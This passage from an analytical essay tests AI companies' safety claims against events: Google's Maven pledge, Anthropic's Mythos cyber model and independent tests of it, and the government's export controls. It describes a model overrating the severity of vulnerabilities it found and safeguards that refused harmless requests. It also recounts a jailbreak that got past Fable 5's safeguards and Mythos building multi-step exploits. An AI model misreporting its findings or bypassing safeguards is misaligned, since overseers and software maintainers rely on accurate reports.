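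Critics could easily call this ethics washing, because Google wrote the principles, decided what they meant and could delete them. The Maven contract was also small. News reports in 2018 put its initial value at $9 million to $15 million and said that Google's sales staff hoped for as much as $250 million a year. Even the larger figure was less than 0.2% of its parent company's revenue that year. In October, Google withdrew from the competition for a much larger Pentagon contract, for cloud computing worth up to $10 billion. It said that it could not be sure the work would fit its AI principles, and that it lacked some of the required security certifications. The missing certifications make the sacrifice look smaller, because Google might have lost the contract anyway.

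Google's withdrawal from Maven is weak evidence that its executives were principled, since they had signed the contract and changed course only when their staff objected. In the earlier model, the protest raised Y, what Google stood to lose by going ahead, because engineers it needed might have left. The employees' protest is better evidence of principle, because they risked their standing with their employer to oppose work that was making it money, and they gained nothing commercially. A company can therefore take a principled position because of its employees rather than its executives, but it will probably keep that position only while those employees are hard to replace and willing to object.

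Google removed the weapons pledge on February 4, 2025, after about six years and eight months. *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (AFP in Fortune, 2025) notes that Pichai had attended President Trump's inauguration a few weeks earlier. Google argued that democracies should lead in the development of AI. That is a serious argument, and people at Google may have come to believe it as China's AI companies improved, but dropping the pledge also opened a large market at a convenient time. The new wording calls for efforts to "align with" international law and human rights. *Google Joins Other Tech Giants In Retreating From Human Rights Commitments* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2025) considers this almost meaningless compared with the old promise.

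Google seems to have suffered little for breaking its promise. Privacy groups criticized it, as in EPIC's *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025), and Senator Markey's office complained of "vague language" in a letter, but no large group of customers left. CSET had described public commitments as a way for a company to tie its hands, but Google's example suggests that they can be weak constraints. The pledge did give outsiders a warning, because Google had to delete it publicly. Fourteen months later, in 2026, Google signed its classified agreement with the Pentagon over the objections of hundreds of employees.

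Maven itself continued without Google. The withdrawal kept Google's own engineers out of the work, but the military found other suppliers, eventually including Anthropic.

### How far the comparison with AI companies goes

All three companies kept cooperating with the government while refusing one demand. Apple gave the FBI Farook's backups, Yahoo complied after it lost, and Google kept its other military business. Anthropic's willingness to serve the Pentagon in nearly everything except its red lines is therefore normal for a company in this position and is not evidence for or against its sincerity.

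The complaint that companies were overruling democracy is also old. A critic in Lawfare objected in 2016 that Apple's refusal deprived citizens of the right to decide, through their representatives, how to balance liberty and safety. In November 2026 a British government spokesperson, quoted by Martin, said that such decisions belonged with "democratically elected governments and independent judges, not in the boardrooms of technology companies". Emil Michael made nearly the same argument about Anthropic. The argument fits Apple and Yahoo better, because the government was ordering them to obey the law as it understood it, whereas the Pentagon was a customer that wanted different contract terms, and Anthropic could decline to sell.

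The government went much further against Anthropic than it had against Google in 2018. Google lost the Maven work but kept its access to every other federal customer. Anthropic refused after Hegseth had threatened to cut it off from the whole government, so its decision is better evidence of its motives than Google's was, if its executives took the threat seriously.

Apple's and Yahoo's refusals also protected their own customers, who might pay for that protection. Anthropic's red lines most benefit Americans whom the government might watch and people whom an autonomous weapon might kill by mistake. Most of them will never subscribe to Claude. This slightly weakens the commercial explanation for the red lines, though customers can admire a company for protecting strangers.

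Apple had a technical advantage that Anthropic lacks. It had built its phones so that it could not read them, so the FBI had to ask it to write new software, and Apple could dispute whether anyone had the power to make it do so. The same kind of design has helped some British customers keep their encryption. Apple cannot switch off Advanced Data Protection for people who had already turned it on, and as of late November 2026 it had set no deadline for them to do so themselves. Those customers kept their encryption for at least 21 months after Apple withdrew the feature from everyone else in Britain. Anthropic's red lines were clauses in a contract, which a future chief executive could quickly drop.

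These three cases are also a biased sample. They are famous because the companies resisted, and Yahoo's became known only because Snowden's leak gave the company a reason to ask for the documents. Other companies may have fought in secret and never been able to say so, while many more probably complied without arguing. The cases show that commitments can weaken within seven or ten years, but not how often they do.

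In one respect, Anthropic will be harder to judge by its later conduct than Apple. The case against a master key for iPhones was about as good in 2026 as it had been in 2016, so Apple would have had trouble justifying a change of position. Amodei's case against autonomous weapons rests largely on the claim that today's models are too unreliable, and models are improving quickly. If Anthropic drops that red line in a few years, it may be responding honestly to better technology or giving in to a large customer. Test results on the models' reliability, published before the company changed its policy, would help outsiders tell which. Better technology would not weaken the case for the red line on surveillance in the same way, because more capable models make mass surveillance easier.

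## Warnings of dangerous models checked against independent tests

Test results can also settle part of the argument about whether AI companies exaggerate their models' dangers. A company that calls a model too dangerous to release is claiming that the model is very capable, and it has an excuse for not letting the public check. Restricting access may also make the model more desirable, because businesses without access may fear that competitors have an advantage.

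OpenAI faced this suspicion in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2, a model that could continue a text in fluent English. It withheld the full version because people might use it to mass-produce spam or fake news, then released larger and larger versions over nine months. By August, two computer science graduates had built a copy with about $50,000 worth of computing. When OpenAI released the full model in November, it said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", and no great wave of misuse followed. The warning was wrong about GPT-2, although later models did make machine-written spam common. Dario Amodei, then a senior researcher at OpenAI, was one of GPT-2's authors.

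### The Mythos announcement and Altman's accusation

Amodei's own company, Anthropic, made a much bigger claim on April 7, 2026. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it said could beat "all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Anthropic said Mythos had already found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been present for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times without catching it.

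Anthropic did not release Mythos to the public. Through Project Glasswing, it gave access to 11 partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organizations that maintain important software, so they could fix their systems before attackers had similar tools. It offered them up to $100 million in free use, after which they would pay $25 per million input tokens (pieces of words) and $125 per million output tokens. Anthropic also donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

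Two weeks later Altman appeared on Core Memory's *The Great Reset At OpenAI* (2026), a podcast episode, and called Anthropic's approach "fear-based marketing". He compared it to telling people about a bomb and then selling them a bomb shelter. Altman runs Anthropic's closest rival, and his company was already attacking it on the same grounds. Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* quotes a memo in which OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, told staff that Anthropic's story was "built on fear, restriction" and control by a small elite. Platformer also pointed out that in 2015 Altman himself had called superhuman AI "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". (The columnist's fiancé works at Anthropic.)

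Altman was right that the warning created demand. Trump officials urged Wall Street banks to test Mythos, according to Platformer. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), published in Fortune, reported that foreign governments and businesses were soon clamoring for access. The free credits also resemble a free trial, and they cost Anthropic less than their face value because Anthropic set the price.

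The bomb shelter comparison leaves out the possibility that other companies would build models like Mythos anyway. Anthropic had said they soon would, and OpenAI did so within weeks. On May 7, 16 days after the podcast, OpenAI adopted much the same policy that Altman had mocked by offering a preview of its own hacking model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, only to vetted defenders of critical infrastructure (Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026)).

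Warnings may also be worse marketing than Altman implied. Gioino (2026) compared AI companies to airlines, which learned that using safety as a selling point can backfire. She argued that a general audience concludes that all AI companies, including Anthropic, are bringing about a dystopia, rather than that Anthropic is the one honest company.

Whether Anthropic exaggerated depends on whether Mythos could do what the company said and whether other models could already do it. Even if Mythos had these abilities and other models did not, keeping it from the public might have been the wrong response.

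### What Mythos could do

The best outside evidence on Mythos's ability comes from the British government's AI Security Institute, which has no competing model to sell. In April, the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported two kinds of test. One was a set of "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos succeeded at 73% of the expert-level tasks. Before April 2025, no model could complete any of them.

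The other test simulated a 32-step attack on a company's network, from first exploring the network to controlling all of it. The institute estimated that a human would need 20 hours. Mythos finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. No earlier model had finished it, and the next best, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps.

The institute's conclusion was narrower than many of the headlines. The simulated company network had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute therefore concluded that Mythos could attack "small, weakly defended" systems once given network access, but could not say how it would do against well-defended ones. Mythos also failed a second simulation, of an industrial control system. Shah reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (2026) that in May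 a newer version completed the industrial simulation in 3 of 10 attempts and the company network simulation in 6 of 10.

Mythos also found real flaws in software that people use. In a May 22 update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic said Mozilla had found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser while testing the model. That was over ten times as many as Mozilla had found with Opus 4.6 in an earlier version, though it may also have searched harder the second time.

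Anthropic had used Mythos to scan more than a thousand open-source projects and found 23,019 possible vulnerabilities, 6,202 of which the model rated high or critical in severity. Human reviewers, mostly from six outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of those 6,202. They found that 1,587 (90.6%) were real, but only 1,094 (62.4%) were as serious as Mythos had rated them. Those results are very good for an automated tool, given that maintainers were complaining about floods of worthless AI-written reports. But six weeks after Anthropic announced "thousands" of serious vulnerabilities, reviewers had confirmed only about a thousand in open-source code, so the April figure probably depended heavily on the model's own ratings.

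Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells data on vulnerabilities, later compared Anthropic's claims with its public ledger of reports. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), he counted 26,153 findings by September, of which maintainers had fixed 202 and Anthropic had withdrawn 245. Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 as fixed. Among findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical severity, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%.

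Only 202 of the findings, less than 1%, had been fixed, partly because Anthropic had reported only about a tenth of them and volunteers need time to make repairs. The withdrawals are more troubling. Garrity thought they cast doubt on Anthropic's updated claim that 91.4% of the findings were real. They don't disprove it, because some 2,100 reports were still unresolved and a maintainer can often reject a bad report faster than fix a good one. Still, the model overrated the severity of its findings, and Anthropic had used those ratings in its publicity.

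Daniel Stenberg, who leads development of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, was less impressed. Anthropic promised him access to Mythos, but after weeks of delay someone else ran it on his code. It reported five vulnerabilities, of which three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug and one was a real vulnerability. In a post quoted on the link-sharing site bubbles.town, he concluded that the hype "so far was primarily marketing". He saw no evidence that Mythos found more advanced problems than earlier tools. Stenberg sold no rival product, so his opinion deserves more weight than Altman's. But curl is a single project, and many people and tools had already searched its code, so Mythos had fewer flaws left to find there than in most software.

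### Whether older models could do it too

Stanislav Fort's company, AISLE, had been using AI to find vulnerabilities since mid-2025. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort gave eight cheaper models the piece of code containing one of Anthropic's showcase discoveries, a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system. All eight found it. The smallest used only 3.6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) at a time and cost $0.11 per million tokens. Only one of the eight fully worked out the OpenBSD flaw, which was harder.

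Fort had done the hardest part of the search by picking the right function out of an enormous program. He also told the models that a certain length value came from the incoming network packet. Attackers can choose what goes into a packet, so this was a strong hint about the flaw, which was that an attacker could send more data than the reserved space could hold.

*Needles and haystacks*, by Semgrep, another security company, tested how much such help mattered. After a reader objected that a useful tool must also recognize safe code, Fort ran a second experiment in which he gave six models the FreeBSD function with its developers' fix.

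| Test | What the models received | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fort | The flawed function and some context | 8 of 8 models found the flaw |
| Fort, follow-up | The same function after the fix | Correctly called safe in 6 of 18 runs |
| Semgrep | The entire file | No model found the flaw |
| Semgrep | The flawed function alone | No model found the main flaw reliably |
| Semgrep | A precise description of how the flaw worked | Models found it reliably |

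The follow-up result shows why finding a flaw in a small sample is a weak test. A model that flags nearly all code as dangerous will also flag the real vulnerabilities. If a model wrongly flagged two-thirds of safe functions, searching 1,000 of them would produce about 670 false alarms. The real false-alarm rate would probably be lower, since most safe code looks less suspicious than a function whose flaw was recently fixed.

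Fort has better evidence in the record of his company, AISLE. It had reported 15 vulnerabilities in OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, including all 12 that OpenSSL fixed in one security release. AISLE used models available before Mythos, and Fort said its best results came from models other than Anthropic's. He was advertising a competing service, but these were real discoveries in carefully checked code. They show that expert teams could already use AI to find old, serious flaws.

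Another security company, Vidoc, gave two available models ordinary coding tools. According to The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*, Opus 4.6 reproduced the OpenBSD discovery in all three of its runs, while GPT-5.4 failed in all three. Anthropic was already selling Opus 4.6, so one of its available models could find a flaw the company had showcased, at least when somebody knew where to look.

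Mythos had a clearer lead in turning flaws into working attacks. Its FreeBSD attack needed more than 1,000 bytes of instructions, but the flaw let through only about 304 at a time, so Mythos split the attack across 15 network requests. None of the models Fort tested proposed this, even when he described the problem to them, though several suggested other approaches that he did not test. This kind of persistence also helped in the British simulation, which no earlier model had completed.

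Mythos didn't keep its lead for long. When Anthropic announced the model, it estimated that another company would need 6 to 18 months to release one with similar skills. On April 30, 23 days later, the British institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed the simulated company attack in 2 of 10 attempts (Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026)). GPT-5.5 also beat Mythos on a range of capture-the-flag tasks. With so few attempts, GPT-5.5's two successes are not meaningfully different from Mythos's three. The newer Mythos succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts in May, but even that doesn't establish a clear lead over GPT-5.5, because equally good models would differ by at least that much about one time in six.

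The security expert Bruce Schneier went too far the other way in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026), which called the project "a fantastic PR move" and said it was "just not true" that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. GPT-5.5 was about as good when he wrote this in June, but in April the institute had found Mythos to be a real advance over every model it had tested. Anthropic was right about the advance but badly overestimated how long it would stay ahead. The mistake flattered the company but may not have been deliberate, since Anthropic could not see what OpenAI was about to release.

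### Whether withholding Mythos was right

Even if a model is dangerous, restricting it may not be the best response. Anthropic argued that attackers can use a flaw as soon as they find it, while defenders have to write a fix, test it and persuade everyone to install it. Early results supported this argument. By May 22 Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious vulnerabilities to open-source maintainers, who had fixed 75. Fixing a serious vulnerability took two weeks on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. If Anthropic had released Mythos to everyone in April, attackers could have found many of the same flaws while maintainers were still fixing them.

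Restricting Mythos still served a purpose despite GPT-5.5, because OpenAI also limited that model's hacking abilities. But anyone can download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards. The AI Security Institute found that DeepSeek's open-weight V4-Pro matched the hacking skills of a Claude model released five months earlier. If Mythos's skills spread at the same speed, withholding it would have given defenders about five months, which is useful only if they spend the time making repairs. The institute cautioned that its result did not predict how quickly open models would catch up with Mythos.

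The restriction also had drawbacks. Fort worried that it would give one company control of an important defensive tool and discourage organizations from using the adequate tools they already had. Stenberg's long wait shows that even the maintainer of very widely used software could have trouble getting access. Schneier, commenting on Anthropic's May 22 update, complained that the company was asking people to trust figures it would not explain in detail. Anthropic had already said in the update that publishing details of unrepaired flaws would put users at risk. Withholding such details is standard practice in the industry, but it meant that nobody could check the biggest numbers when they were making headlines.

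Anthropic may also have held Mythos back because it lacked computing power. According to The Decoder, the Financial Times cited several people who said the company was waiting until it had enough to serve customers. If they were right, Anthropic was presenting a shortage as caution, at least in part. It could have lacked both the computing power and the safeguards for a release.

Anthropic's next actions fit either explanation. On May 22 it said that no company, including itself, had strong enough safeguards to release a model like Mythos, but it released one 18 days later, on June 9. Anthropic said it had doubled the number of people working on safeguards in the month before the launch. The British tests measured what Mythos could do, not whether its safeguards were ready, so they can't show whether the quick release reflected fast engineering or commercial impatience.

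### The June export controls

The June model came in two versions. Fable 5, for the general public, had safety software that blocked many requests related to hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners. Within days, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way of wording requests, known as a jailbreak, that got past Fable 5's safeguards.

Herrera and Nolan reported that Amazon told Anthropic about the problem. On June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on a call about something else, and they referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The next evening Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get government approval before letting any foreign national use either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities, so it shut both models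 off for everyone by 10 p.m.

The administration and Anthropic disagreed about the hours before the order. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) reports both accounts. An official said the administration had spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, while a source at the company said the government called at 1 p.m., gave it 90 minutes and would not explain the threat. According to Fortune (2026), White House AI adviser David Sacks wrote that the administration had asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw Fable, and that Amodei refused. Anthropic did not publicly dispute that it had kept the model online until the order. It argued that recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people over one "narrow potential jailbreak" would stop every AI company from releasing new models.

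The government had a reasonable argument. Anthropic had said for two months that this kind of model was dangerous without safeguards, and it admitted that no safeguards could be perfect. Then one of its investors got past its safeguards within days. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness" and could have avoided the order by pausing access. Herrera and Nolan, citing The Washington Post, reported that officials already distrusted the company because it had added about 50 organizations to its Mythos access list after the government approved an earlier list.

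The technical evidence mostly favors Anthropic, although much of it came from the company. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) said the Amazon researchers got Fable to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an attack. When Anthropic tried the same tasks on weaker models, it reported that several found the same vulnerabilities and that all of them, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the demonstration. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, told Axios that the researchers had asked questions any defender might ask and that the government's response was "way out of line". Anthropic had shared the report with her. The government did not publish its order, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) noted, so outsiders could not compare its reasons with Anthropic's.

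Fort's criticism in April and Anthropic's defense in June both relied on the argument that weaker models could do the task in question. This didn't contradict Anthropic's claim that Mythos was exceptional, because the Amazon jailbreak had unlocked only routine work. But it made AI hacking sound much less frightening than the company had when it launched Mythos.

The dispute ended with an agreement. On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and agencies, and on June 30 it lifted the controls. Anthropic trained new safety software that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also refused more harmless requests. It also promised the government early access to powerful new models, staff to help test them and computing power for research. Fable returned on July 1, 19 days after the order. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models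 are back online after a two-week government standoff*, pointed out that open hostility with the administration could have hindered Anthropic's share sale.

### When the government acts on a company's warning

Even if Anthropic's warnings were only advertising, they drew unwanted government attention in June. An administration official told Axios that no other model was a national security threat because none surpassed "the bar that Mythos set". Yet on June 22 OpenAI updated GPT-5.5-Cyber, which scored 85.6% on CyberGym, a test of reproducing known vulnerabilities, while Mythos 5 scored 83.8% (Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026)). OpenAI's model stayed available to its vetted users, including foreign partners, while Anthropic's did not. Anthropic's louder warnings may explain some of this difference in treatment, but so may the administration's hostility toward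 the company since the Pentagon dispute.

The loss is little evidence of whether Anthropic was sincere in April, because under the test set out earlier, a loss is evidence of principle only if the company expected it. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had informed the government of the June 9 release several times and that nobody had objected. An executive planning a publicity campaign in April could easily have missed the risk that officials would take the warning literally and shut the product down.

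Anthropic's conduct on June 12 is more informative and gives critics some support. The company had a reported hole in the safeguards of a model it considered dangerous, and it kept selling the model while it argued. A company that cared only about safety might have paused sales for a few days to be sure. But if Anthropic had already checked the report and found nothing that weaker models couldn't do, a pause would not have reduced any danger and would have encouraged the government to demand a recall after every jailbreak. The decision fits the charge that Anthropic acts on its beliefs selectively, when it can afford to, but it also fits an honest technical judgment.

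Anthropic did not weaken its claims about the model to get it back. Its June 30 post still said that Mythos 5 could find and exploit vulnerabilities "more effectively than any other model", although OpenAI's model had just beaten it on CyberGym. The claim was stronger than the public evidence, though one test isn't enough to determine which model was better overall. A company that feared more controls would have had a reason to make its model sound weaker, so either Anthropic believed the claim or it still expected the benefits of making it to outweigh the risk.

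Future warnings should be better evidence of sincerity, because every AI company now knows that the government may act on them. That risk also gives companies a reason to say less about what their models can do, though keeping quiet may not protect them for long. Sobhan reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026) that by July 1 the government had also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

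## Safety promises and lobbying when they had a price

On February 24, 2026, the day Hegseth gave Amodei his ultimatum, Anthropic published a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The new version dropped the company's promise, in place since 2023, to stop building more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind. Two days later Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand, keeping a safety position that threatened its business. The promise it had dropped might soon have threatened its business as well.

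### The promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) deals with catastrophic risks, such as a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. Originally, if a model showed a certain dangerous ability, Anthropic had to put a matching set of safeguards in place, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). ASL-3, which the company first applied in May 2025, includes software that blocks dangerous questions about biology and stronger protection against theft of the model. Under the early versions, Anthropic would pause development and release if it couldn't prepare the safeguards in time, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains.

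Under the original wording, quoted by PC Gamer, the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" when safeguards fall behind. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the last version before the change, still described a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable. A footnote let Anthropic lower its requirements if a competitor passed the same danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, but otherwise Anthropic had to stop even if nobody else did.

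Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The difference is clearest for models that could greatly speed up AI research. Anthropic thinks any developer of such a model should be able to argue convincingly that even a powerful state could not steal it and cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself promises ambitious security research, detailed records of its AI development, tests of Claude's behavior and public reports. These measures would not guarantee that a foreign government could not steal the model.

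Anthropic (2026) explained the change in a post the same day. The company said its tests were ambiguous. Claude passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low, but laboratory trials took so long that newer models came out before the results. Washington had also lost interest in safety rules. One company might also be unable to build the strictest safeguards alone, since the research organization RAND considered the highest level of security "currently not possible". Firstpost reported that the company also cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider.

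Anthropic's main argument was that a careful company that stops alone leaves the least careful ones to set the pace. If that is right, keeping the old promise could have made the world less safe. But any AI company would like to believe this, because it justifies carrying on. Anthropic had competitors in 2023 too, and could have foreseen that they might not stop.

Anthropic said that the situation it feared, in which it paused while others pushed ahead, had not yet arisen. It had put ASL-3 in place "at reasonable costs", and it gave up the promise before reaching the levels that looked much more expensive. A company that keeps its promises only while they are affordable would behave this way. But an honest company that realizes it can't keep a promise should also say so before the time comes to keep it. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic is "basically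 giving up on hard commitments", but that admitting this openly shows more integrity than silently breaking them later.

Anthropic still promises to delay a model in two situations. The first is when it has, or will soon have, a model that could transform research and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The second is when every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that it is safe, and Anthropic will then match them before going ahead. Neither situation is likely in a close race. OpenAI matched Mythos's hacking skills within weeks, so Anthropic would rarely have clear evidence of a long lead, and the second promise doesn't apply if even one competitor with such a model can't make a strong safety case.

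In April Anthropic added a sentence clarifying that it remained free to pause whenever it thought best (Anthropic, 2026). This created no new obligation, since any company is free to pause. But Anthropic kept Mythos from the general public that spring, after dropping the promise, so its restraint did not depend entirely on that promise.

Nothing public suggests that the Pentagon had asked for the change, and the policy covers which models Anthropic builds, not what customers may do with them. The timing is still useful evidence because the same executives made both decisions. They were willing to risk a great deal for the red lines, but not to risk falling behind their competitors. That fits the charge that Anthropic was selective, but it also fits a belief that refusing the Pentagon would do some good while pausing without its competitors would not.

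Anthropic had loosened the policy before. In May 2025, the month it first applied ASL-3, it narrowed the security standard so it no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders, such as employees with the skill to steal a model. Anthropic called this a minor revision. It has also reported its own lapses, including a round of tests in 2024 that it finished three days late. A company that reports a three-day delay is probably not hiding every failure, although admitting small lapses is also an easy way to look honest.

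### What Anthropic lets outsiders check

The new policy gives outsiders more information even though it binds the company less. Anthropic must publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. If the risks that competitors already create play a major role in its decision to go ahead, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report, as well as Amodei and the officer responsible for the policy. Outside reviewers must not have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal ties to anyone there, and they may publish their criticism.

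Anthropic has to commission a full outside review only under two narrow conditions: the model can compress two years of AI progress into one, and the public version of the report leaves out information that a safety researcher would need to judge the risk. People inside Anthropic's governance decide whether those conditions apply. Since late April, the trust has been able to request a review and has had to approve the reviewers, which makes it a little harder for executives to choose friendly ones.

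In October 2026 Anthropic went further, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* that six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto them. This is better evidence of principle than a pledge, because METR could publish something damaging when Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public. It is also some evidence for Amodei's "race to the top", since OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organizations, including METR, a month later. OpenAI can, however, ask them to delay publication.

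In his February 26 statement, Amodei said that Anthropic had also given up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party. That is more than the full value of the Pentagon agreement, but the figure is Anthropic's own. The ban also benefits Anthropic by making it harder for Chinese competitors to learn from Claude's answers.

### "Not a safe AI company"

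On November 18, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signers accuse Anthropic of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public" while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for self-serving regulation". They also object that the company warns about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, "yet races to build it first". Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

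The signers include the economist Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the law professors Lawrence Lessig and Laurence Tribe. They disagree about what AI companies should do instead. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute wants far stricter limits on AI, while Guillaume Verdon founded a movement to build it as fast as possible. Their agreement shows that distrust of Anthropic is widespread, but not that any particular complaint is correct. Some signers have interests of their own. Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI and now runs another AI company, and Dan Hendrycks, who heads the Center for AI Safety, has advised xAI. Most of the mathematicians and philosophers on the list have no obvious stake.

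Anthropic announced the new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in a long public post and explained what it was dropping, so the word "quietly" does not fit. The complaint about self-improving AI is stronger. *"Not a safe AI company"* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the organizers as saying that Anthropic warns of this danger while presenting the same ability to investors as a central advantage. A technology can be both dangerous and commercially valuable, but a company that earns more by building it first has a reason to underestimate the danger.

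Anthropic has long had an answer to the general point. In a passage of Claude's constitution quoted in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026), it calls its work "a calculated bet". The company argues that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have developers who care about safety at the front. But this argument could justify almost any decision to go faster. It would be more convincing if Anthropic also supported rules that slowed every company down, including itself. Its record on legislation offers some evidence of whether it does.

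### Audits of what companies promise

Studies that compare several companies put Anthropic near the top of a group with low marks. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* of December 2025, a panel of outside experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, governance and information sharing. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind received a C, and the other five companies received grades in the D range. No company scored above a D for its plans to keep control of AI more capable than people. The institute campaigns for strict regulation and its chair later signed the statement against Anthropic, so it had no reason to flatter the company. But the experts graded Anthropic before it dropped its promise to pause.

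*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), by Jennifer Wang and colleagues, scored 16 companies on eight commitments they had made to the Biden administration in 2023, such as testing models before release and protecting them from theft. The researchers wrote a detailed scoring guide and looked for public evidence that each company had kept its promises. The average score was about half of the possible points. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, ahead of the company best known for safety. On protecting models from theft, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

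A company with good security may score zero because it says little about it. Both audits also rely heavily on what companies publish, which favors those that write a lot about safety. None of these scores shows what a company would do if keeping a commitment became expensive.

Wilfley and colleagues also looked at how OpenAI used the words they counted on its website. Of the 16 articles that mention ethics, 11 do so only once. The article with the most mentions announced a new chief compliance officer, whose previous job title at Uber had included "ethics". OpenAI had filed 52 research articles under "Ethics & Safety", but only 7 used the word "ethics" in the text. The share was higher among its research papers, with 31 of 180 using some form of the word. These counts suggest that OpenAI applied the label freely, but Wang's team still ranked it first for keeping its promises to the White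 House.

### How much the red lines allowed

The red lines allowed Anthropic to do a lot of military work. In November 2024 it agreed with Palantir and Amazon to supply Claude to American intelligence and defense agencies. News outlets reported that the military used Claude through Palantir in the January 2026 raid that captured Nicolás Maduro. During the strikes on Iran, US Central Command used Claude in Palantir's Maven system to assess intelligence, identify targets and simulate battles, according to press reports collected by Abiri. The military kept using Claude after Trump's ban because it was too deeply built into classified systems to remove quickly.

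One of those reports is dated February 28, the day Claude reached first place in the App Store. Some people who downloaded Claude that day probably thought they were rewarding a company for staying out of the war, when its model was being used to fight it. Critics see this as how safety branding works, with two narrow limits earning the company credit for much more restraint than it has shown.

Anthropic's defenders reply that the company never claimed to oppose military use, and that this was clear from Amodei's February statement. When he discussed the strike on the school in Minab in June, he could have said only that he did not know whether the military had used Claude, but he added that such a use would not have crossed the red lines. That remark was poor advertising, and it is good evidence that he was not trying to make the limits look wider than they were.

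He was candid, but the lines may still be in the wrong place. A model too unreliable to strike without a human decision may also suggest the wrong target, and an officer with hundreds of suggestions to review may approve one without checking it properly. If so, Anthropic's own argument supports a stricter limit than the one it defended. That limit would have cost the company much more, because the military was already using Claude for targeting. It is hard to tell whether Anthropic drew the line where it did because it trusted human review or because it wanted to keep the customer.

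### The accusation of regulatory capture

In October 2025 David Sacks, a technology investor who was then Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of running a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a wave of state laws that he said were hurting startups. He was responding to an essay in which Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, described his fear of the systems the company was building.

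Amodei answered a week later that Anthropic sells to tens of thousands of startups and would gain nothing by harming them. He also pointed out that California's SB 53, which Anthropic had supported, exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million from its main requirements.

The exemption matters because this kind of capture depends on fixed costs. Suppose a law costs every AI developer $5 million a year. A company with $10 billion in revenue would pay 0.05% of it, while one with $50 million would pay 10% and might close. If the law exempts the smaller company, the larger one gains no such advantage. The table shows whom three proposals would have affected and who supported them.

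| Proposal | Whom it would restrict | Anthropic | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (2024) | Developers of models costing over $100 million to train | Asked for changes, then gave cautious support | OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it; the governor vetoed it |
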